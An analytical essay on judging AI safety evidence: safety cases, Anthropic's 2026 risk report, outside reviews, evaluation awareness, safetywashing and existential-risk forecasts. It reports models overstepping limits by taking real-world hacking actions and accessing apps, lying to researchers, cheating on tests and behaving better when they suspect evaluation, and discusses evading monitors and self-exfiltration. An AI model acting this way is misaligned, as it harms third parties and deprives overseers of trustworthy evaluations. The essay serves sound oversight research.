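One of Carlsmith's biggest concerns about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. Somebody has to decide which research is safe enough to continue, and one large project is easier to watch than hundreds of small ones, but whoever ran that project could have enormous power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects more broadly that if rules restrict access to the best models, only groups rich enough to train their own or ruthless enough to steal them will have the most powerful technology. It points out that large differences in power have often led to violence and subjugation, and argues for open models instead.

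The historical record is a good reason for concern, but open models make misuse easier, and nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. An unrestricted race could also leave one company or country, or an AI system, with most of the power. A better answer is for the proposal itself to divide control. MIRI's draft requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to agree before certain training runs, and Plan A calls for dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Carlsmith is more comfortable with national regulation, since governments already regulate dangerous industries.

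### Backlash and false reassurance

A badly designed rule could turn people against AI safety. For example, a poorly written limit might ban a popular medical chatbot, and an opposition party might then win the next election by promising to repeal all AI rules. Carlsmith warns about this kind of backlash, in which a policy divides people without making them safer. Jedlička describes more generally how one movement provokes an opposing one and how people resist pressure that seems to threaten their freedom.

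There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be for AI. Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Carlsmith's answer is to develop the ability to slow down ("the brakes") before deciding whether to use it. That gives voters less to object to, but they may also see less reason to pay for it.

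A remedy that fails may still make people feel safe, which makes the failure harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A company that trusts its tests too much may give a model more freedom than it would have given an untested one.

Suppose a test cuts the risk of catastrophe from each launch from 2% to 1%. If the test gives a company the confidence to launch three systems instead of one, the total risk rises from 2% to about 3%. But if the company would have launched three systems anyway, the test cuts the total risk from about 6% to about 3%.

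## Judging evidence that an AI system is safe enough

Before a company launches a model, a regulator could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The idea comes from older industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, a British public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator explain in writing why its platform was safe. That put the burden of proof on the operators, who knew their platforms best.

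A safety case doesn't have to show that anyone has solved alignment. A company could write a good one for a badly misaligned model that was too weak to do much harm.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as this invented one: "Over the next six months, this model will not cause a catastrophe while it writes and tests software inside our company." For the claim to be false, the model would have to be able to cause a catastrophe, try to, and get past the people watching it. The company can argue against each step:

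| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do enough damage | It failed to break into a practice copy of the company's network | It failed on purpose |
| It won't try | It did nothing seriously wrong in 2,000 tempting test situations | It knew they were tests |
| People would stop it | A monitoring system caught 90 of 100 staged attacks | A real attack would be harder to spot than the staged ones |

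Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. If one of them is true, the argument fails even if the company reported all its evidence accurately.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it would try if it could, and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. The risk is then 0.15% (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1).

The second sub-claim is the weakest. If the model behaved well in all 2,000 tests, the company can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.15% of situations like those. But a heavily used model might encounter 100,000 such situations a day, and it could still misbehave in about 150 of them. And if the model can recognise tests, the tests are not much like real use.

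The same skill would weaken the other two sub-claims, because a model that recognised tests could also hide its abilities and choose when to attack. The three chances might then be 50%, 20% and 60%, which would make the risk 6%, or forty times as high.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August is a real argument of this kind. It mainly covers misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The reporting period ends on 15 July, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

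The misalignment section is about a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, leaving a back door for a future model, or copying itself to outside computers. It concludes that the risk is low, after rating it "very low" in February. The argument deals separately with three kinds of misalignment:

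| Kind of misalignment | How worrying is it? | Would people stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and present nearly all the time | It is very unlikely to exist | Only somewhat likely |
| Unknown and present only in particular contexts | The expected harm is low | Likely |

Nearly all of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. If that claim is false, the lack of evidence of secret misbehaviour offers little reassurance, because the models could misbehave without being detected.

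Anthropic gives several reasons to think it would have noticed severe misalignment. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed none. When researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the results were not subtle. A model that tried to do harm would probably try more than once, and monitors could see at least some of the attempts. These are decent reasons, but all of them come from models that people did catch. Anthropic itself lists as limitations that models could have stronger covert capabilities and could change suddenly as they get bigger.

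Some of the evidence was out of date almost immediately. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, ten days before Anthropic published the risk report, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts by then.

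Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. These results make it harder to accept that known misalignment is little more than trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic did take the wider run of incidents into account. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next model explains the change from "very low" to "low" by greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about hacking tests.

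The section on weapons had a simpler problem. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, a reader could have checked every step of an argument that relied on the filters and still missed the mistake, because finding it required checking whether the filters were on.

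The report also rates the risk from automated research as "low", but the evidence for that rating has weakened. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's best tests of models' ability to automate research have saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to show how much further models have improved.

### What outside reviewers found

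Most of the outside review came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized the arguments for them.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several sub-claims weak and worried that the model's awareness of tests had distorted the results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the section's evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

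In both cases METR was reassured partly by what had happened since the launch. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and nobody had reported that it had automated research in any important field. That is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but a regulator deciding before a launch won't have it, and nobody would have it for the first superintelligence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement is important because the threshold only gives early warning if someone notices soon after a model crosses it.

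Reviewers also depend on the company for access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also have requested an outside review. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not done so and recommends that it request one next time.

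Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Transluce researchers will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

When reviewers get better access, everyone else may still not see better evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but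 they have to trust METR about the rest.

### Why "low risk" from one model is not low risk to humanity

Even if Anthropic's ratings are right, they cover only particular models at one company up to a particular date. To use invented numbers, suppose "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each model, and the world's developers launch 30 such models in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3%. The extinction risk would be lower, because most of those catastrophes would not kill everyone. But other developers may be less careful than Anthropic, which would raise the risk.

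A model can also be fairly safe itself and still help build a dangerous one, which is why METR's doubt about the early warning threshold matters. If the July models were already speeding up AI research a lot, much of the danger they added would appear in the risk reports for later models, perhaps at other companies.

### Models that suspect a test

Doubts about test awareness have become more serious since August. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

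Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test, while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass about 97% of the time, so a pass only lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 9.7%, which is almost no reassurance.

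That is close to the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. The important question is how much its suspicion changes its behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that awareness of a test had affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema complains that Anthropic barely discusses whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

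A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. On a task where models often cheat, peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the most telling change from an earlier experiment and calls the results very tentative.

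OpenAI researchers found, by contrast, that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning when the researchers wanted to see if it would stop.

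So a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. This is reassuring when the model has honestly misunderstood the test, but it is little help in judging a model that wants to deceive its developers. That model would also try to work out the purpose of the test and use what it learned to get a good score.

Many companies have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning, and step in if something looks wrong. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour, and accepts that each approach has shortcomings.

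A failed test is still informative and deserves more weight than a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning shows that it believed it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 believed this when it was dealing with real people.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but decided against it after the model failed tests. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers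 and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable launch because of safety tests, even when no law requires it to, but weaker evidence that the tests would stop a really dangerous model. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because researchers could see it misbehaving, and a model better at deception might have passed.

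The decision also applied only to the release. A company can use a model internally without releasing it, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. Development continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. As with repeated auditing, each new version is another chance for a bad model to pass.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A rising safety score can also mislead people about how much progress safety researchers are making. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is.

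They took the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale which best captures the differences between models. That one scale accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so they used a model's position on it as its general capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. Some approximate results were:

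| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.8 |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (one common measure) | 0.2 |
| Avoiding social bias in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −0.4 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.9 |

A company could train a bigger model and announce its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, even though the score would have risen without any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They recommend that safety researchers work on benchmarks where scores don't rise automatically as models get more capable.

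The improvement is still valuable despite the correlation, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is more useful and in some ways safer. But somebody who claims that a research programme reduced risk needs to show that the programme caused the improvement. The last row, by contrast, shows a danger that grows with capability unless developers act to reduce it, because more capable models know more that could help somebody build a weapon.

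One way around the problem is to compare a model with itself. In their August study, Chen and colleagues measured the same small models before and after AI agents retrained them, so the better scores could not have come from switching to a bigger model.

Test awareness makes the problem worse. On peralice's wider set of cheating tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 had lied about some of its solutions, and it also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, so Anthropic may not have been as close to solving that kind of cheating as the result suggested. If models score better because they have become better at recognising tests, their safety scores will rise with their capability even if they are no safer.

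### Whether safety cases should set the pace

Some people want the pace of AI development to depend on safety cases. To deploy a new model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape control. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

Westover (2026) argues against this rule in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a November essay for the AI Futures Project. He thinks it would be a mistake even with a perfect test for whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Somebody could steal a company's algorithms before it had deployed anything dangerous. Stopping may also take longer than the company expects, so a rule that applies only when a model becomes dangerous could take effect too late. Rival countries have little reason to believe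 a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. Companies might also avoid releasing models or testing the models' hacking abilities, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors to make confusing judgement calls under heavy commercial pressure, and companies to continue acting dangerously with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, or delay development for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

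In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, so they treated it largely as paperwork.

Westover would start with limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement of a model's safety. For example, companies could be allowed to use only models at least six months old for AI research, or the government could cap the computing power they use for that research. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment, and governments would try to agree on an international ban.

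His objections about theft and timing depend partly on how a regulator writes the rule. The regulator could make protection against theft part of the top claim and ask for the safety case before training instead of before release. Anthropic's August report already covers internal use and a model the company doesn't plan to release.

The objection about judgement is harder to fix. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, strict auditors should refuse, and the rule would amount to a pause. Westover predicts that they won't be strict. METR's review in May shows how that could happen without bad faith. METR found the argument inadequate but believed the conclusion. Under a binding rule, an auditor in that position would have to choose between halting a company whose model it thought was safe and approving an argument it thought was bad. Many would probably approve the argument.

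Still, safety cases have advantages. The developer has to show that its system is safe, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. Regulators can use safety cases to allow a harmless model and stop a dangerous one, which they can't do with a fixed limit on computing power. The company also has to write down its reasons, so other people can challenge them. For example, METR could catch the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had put the survey in its report.

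Even with fixed limits, somebody will eventually have to judge when to relax them, since a model is not safe just because it is six months old. For now, it is more sensible to set a limit that companies can't argue their way past, and to use safety cases only to impose stricter conditions on particular models. A bad safety case could then fail to add restrictions that a model needs, but it couldn't let a company exceed the limit.

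### Ratings of whole companies

Investors, journalists and politicians don't usually have time to read a 186-page report, so outside groups also rate the companies. Two of the best-known ratings measure different things:

| | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look at | How a company identifies, analyses and controls risks, and who is responsible for them | A wider range, including current harms, openness, governance and plans for controlling superintelligence |
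| Form of the rating | Percentage | School-style letter grades from a panel of independent experts |
| Highest overall result | 35%, for Anthropic | C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI (December 2025 edition) |

Anthropic is at or near the top of both sets of results, and no company does well in either. The scores are on different scales and neither is a probability, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company has a 65% chance of causing a disaster. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on superintelligence, which is a reason to look at the separate grades and the evidence behind them as well as the overall grade.

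Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish and promise, so they are useful for comparing policies and embarrassing companies that have none, but much less useful for predicting what a model will do. OpenAI shared the highest overall grade in December 2025, and its models broke into Hugging Face's systems the following summer. A company with weak models and hardly any safety policies might deserve its poor grade and still pose less danger today than a top-rated company.

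The grade most relevant to extinction is for "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable AI. No company got above a D in the December 2025 edition.

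## Estimating how much a proposal lowers the risk

A company could improve its grade for existential safety without anyone knowing whether extinction had become less likely. To measure how much a proposal lowers the risk, people need to estimate the risk with and without the proposal, and they already disagree enormously about the risk without it.

### Estimates of the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages.

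The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. This gave people a reason to take a distant question seriously, but it rewarded them for knowing what other forecasters think rather than for being right.

The median AI expert saw a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the organisers' definition of extinction. The median superforecaster put those chances at 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates were about six and eight times as high, respectively.

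Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when forecasts won't be tested for decades. There were also more ordinary reasons. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

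The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the two sides' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of more than 150 to 1.

Surveys reach far more people, who spend far less time on each answer. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked 1,321 of them for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

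Knowing how to build AI doesn't make somebody an expert on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Estimates also depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question.

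The newest large panel is more recent than the tournament but doesn't ask about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100, at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users' average for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about three points of that from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

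Some of the people closest to the technology give much higher figures. Scribner quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Irving set no date for his estimate of about 50%.

| Who | What happens | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
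| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
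| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | No date | About 50% |

Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. The researchers' 5% includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and the panel's 10% includes disasters that leave most people alive. But Hubinger's figure covers a narrower outcome and a much shorter period than most of the others and is still higher than nearly all of them, so he does disagree with the forecasters.

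### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Countries that sign a treaty probably differ in many other ways from countries that don't. If we ask forecasters for the risk in each case and subtract, the difference may therefore include more than the treaty's effect.

In an invented example with 100 possible futures, the United States and China get on well in half and badly in the other half. Signing the treaty lowers the risk by two percentage points in every case.

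| | They sign the treaty | They don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Relations are good (50 futures) | 40 futures, 8% risk | 10 futures, 10% risk |
| Relations are bad (50 futures) | 5 futures, 28% risk | 45 futures, 30% risk |
| All 100 futures | 45 futures, 10.2% risk | 55 futures, 26.4% risk |

A forecaster who understood this world perfectly would put the risk at 10.2% with the treaty and 26.4% without it. The difference, about 16 points, is eight times the treaty's real effect. Most of it exists because countries that get on well are more likely to sign and would have been safer anyway.

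The error can also make a helpful proposal look harmful. If governments would adopt an emergency shutdown only after an AI system had escaped, the risk would be higher in futures with a shutdown than in futures without one, even if the shutdown saved many lives. Similarly, people in intensive care die more often than people at home because they were sicker to begin with.

It is easy to make this mistake with the 2026 panel's forecasts. The panel put the risk by 2100 five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that such comparisons partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress. They do so only partly because AI might progress slowly for different reasons. The technology might hit a natural limit, a war might destroy chip factories, or governments might agree to slow AI down, and these would leave people in very different amounts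 of danger. So the forecasts don't show that a law to slow AI would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A to E have the same weakness.

One of the highest estimates of 2026 is also conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even if he is right, a reader can't tell how much regulation would lower that risk without also knowing his estimate with regulation and why governments would have introduced it.

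A better question holds everything the same up to the moment of decision. For example, forecasters could be asked, "Suppose the Senate is split evenly on this treaty on 1 March 2028, and the vice-president decides by tossing a coin. What is the risk if the coin lands heads, and what is it if the coin lands tails?" The coin toss makes the two worlds identical until the decision, though a real treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Forecasters may still get the answer wrong, but they will be estimating the effect of the treaty itself.

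### Breaking the effect into stages

Most people have no intuition about whether an audit law would cut extinction risk by 0.1 or 3 percentage points. They may do better with smaller questions, such as whether the law will pass, whether companies will obey it, whether it will make their AI systems safer, and how much that would change the chance of a catastrophe.

Take an invented law that makes developers hire auditors to look for hidden goals in their models and fix any they find. A careful analyst might give these ranges:

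| Stage | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption: the chance that the law passes | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Compliance: the share of the danger that comes from developers who obey | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Effect on AI systems: the share of dangerous models that audits catch and developers fix | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Effect on catastrophe: the extinction risk from such models if nobody fixes them | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |

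Multiplying the low figures gives a reduction of 0.002 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1%). Multiplying the high ones gives about 5.8 points, which is 2,880 times as large.

The four stages are unlikely to all turn out at their lowest or all at their highest. If the analyst is 90% sure of each range separately, the ranges are independent, and each is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range runs from about 0.006 points to about 2 points. This is a factor of about 350, hardly wider than the last stage's range alone. The last stage contributes about 94% of the uncertainty, measured as variance on that scale.

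The analyst can therefore narrow her estimate most by studying the last stage. Learning the exact chance that Congress would pass the law would barely change her final range, while narrowing the last stage to between 1% and 10% would shrink that range from a factor of 350 to about 15. Unfortunately, the last stage is also the one people have argued about for years.

The same uncertainty matters much less when she compares two laws that deal with the same danger. Suppose a second law is just as likely to pass and to be obeyed, but its audits would catch twice as many dangerous models. It would lower the risk by twice as much, whether that risk is 0.1% or 30%. People who disagree about how likely extinction is can therefore still agree on which law is better, though perhaps not on whether either is worth passing.

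Multiplication can be misleading because the stages often depend on each other. For example, a stricter law would catch more dangerous models but have less chance of passing. Sienicki and Sienicki, who give no numerical probability of extinction, also warn against multiplying the same set of factors for every route to catastrophe, because the routes work differently. An analyst who follows their advice would do a separate calculation for each route.

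A chain of multiplied probabilities also can't produce a negative number, so any harm the law does has to be estimated in a separate chain. In the example, the middle of the combined range is a reduction of about 0.1 points, but the average reduction is about 0.5 points because the highest values pull it up. If there were a 20% chance that the law helped a reckless rival and so raised extinction risk by five points, that would add one point of risk on average. This is more than the 0.5 points the law removes, so the law would do more harm than good.

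### Microdooms and the price of risk

Percentages are awkward for small effects, so some people in AI safety measure risk reduction in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. More than eight billion people are alive, so if the catastrophe is extinction, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives on average. The invented audit law would avert somewhere between 60 and 20,000 microdooms.

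In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same reasoning without the word "microdoom". He suggests that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it would surely be worth doing, because it would save over eight million lives on average. His figure is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the reduction would be 100 microdooms, or about 800,000 lives, which would still be a great deal for a group of mathematicians to achieve.

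Averting a microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average, but those are not 8,000 people anyone will ever be able to identify. The average comes from a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody, and the effort will almost certainly save nobody.

Putting a price on a microdoom is easy once someone has put a price on a life. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Even at $1 million, a microdoom is worth about $8 billion. A pause that cost the world economy $3 trillion would then have to avert 375 microdooms to be worthwhile, or less than 0.04 percentage points of risk. (This ignores people who might die waiting for medicines that the pause delayed.)

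*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner should accept in return for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. Suppose a person would accept at most a 4% chance of death to double their income for life. If everyone felt the same, a technology that would double all incomes would be worth building only if it carried no more than a 4% chance of killing everyone. Setting a limit this way requires a view about what people want, but not an estimate of the actual risk.

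Prices like these are more useful for showing that the subject deserves money than for deciding where to spend it. At $8 billion per microdoom, a $100 million research programme pays for itself if it averts one-eightieth of a microdoom. No method can distinguish such a programme from one that does nothing or makes things very slightly worse, so a supporter could justify almost any project by guessing a small positive number. A claim about microdooms should therefore come with the chain of stages behind it and the evidence for the stage with the widest range.

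### Conditional trees

If the answer depends mostly on the baseline risk, it would help to know which events in the next few years should change people's estimates of that risk. Conditional trees are one way to find these events. Forecasters start with the long-run outcome and suggest near-term questions that will have a clear answer. For each question, they estimate the probability of a "yes", the long-run risk after a "yes", and the long-run risk after a "no".

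Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 20% and considers three questions, all invented:

| Question about the next three years | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model copy itself outside its developer's control and survive for a month? | 10% | 40% | 17.8% | 4 points |
| Will the best model pass a certain science exam? | 50% | 22% | 18% | 2 points |
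| Will an AI system seize control of a country's army? | 0.1% | 90% | 19.9% | 0.14 points |

The average change is how far the forecaster expects her estimate to move, in either direction, when she learns the answer. For the first question it is 10% of 20 points plus 90% of 2.2 points, or about 4 points. The question about the escaped model is the most useful one to watch because it has the largest average change. The army question has a small average change, even though it sounds the most important, because the answer will almost certainly be "no" and she already expects that. The exam result is hard to predict, but learning it would change her estimate little.

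The next layer of the tree adds a question about what would matter after each answer. If a model did survive outside its developer's control, the forecaster might want to know whether governments stopped training within six months. Perhaps she thinks there is a 50% chance they would, and that the risk would be 25% if they did and 55% if they didn't, which averages to the 40% in the table.

These branches are conditional forecasts, so they show what to watch for but not necessarily what to change. For example, if a government hid the news that a model had escaped, the public answer to whether one had escaped would change from "yes" to "no", but nobody would be safer.

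Trees may be most useful for people who disagree. A sceptic and a worried forecaster can each fill in the table and publish it before the answers are known. If both say they would change their estimates a lot after a "yes", the question is worth paying to answer. More evidence of that kind won't settle their argument if neither would change their estimate whatever the answer.

### How reliable the judges are

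The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's short-term forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

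The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, even though that result seems to favor the experts, who were also the more worried group. This was partly because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

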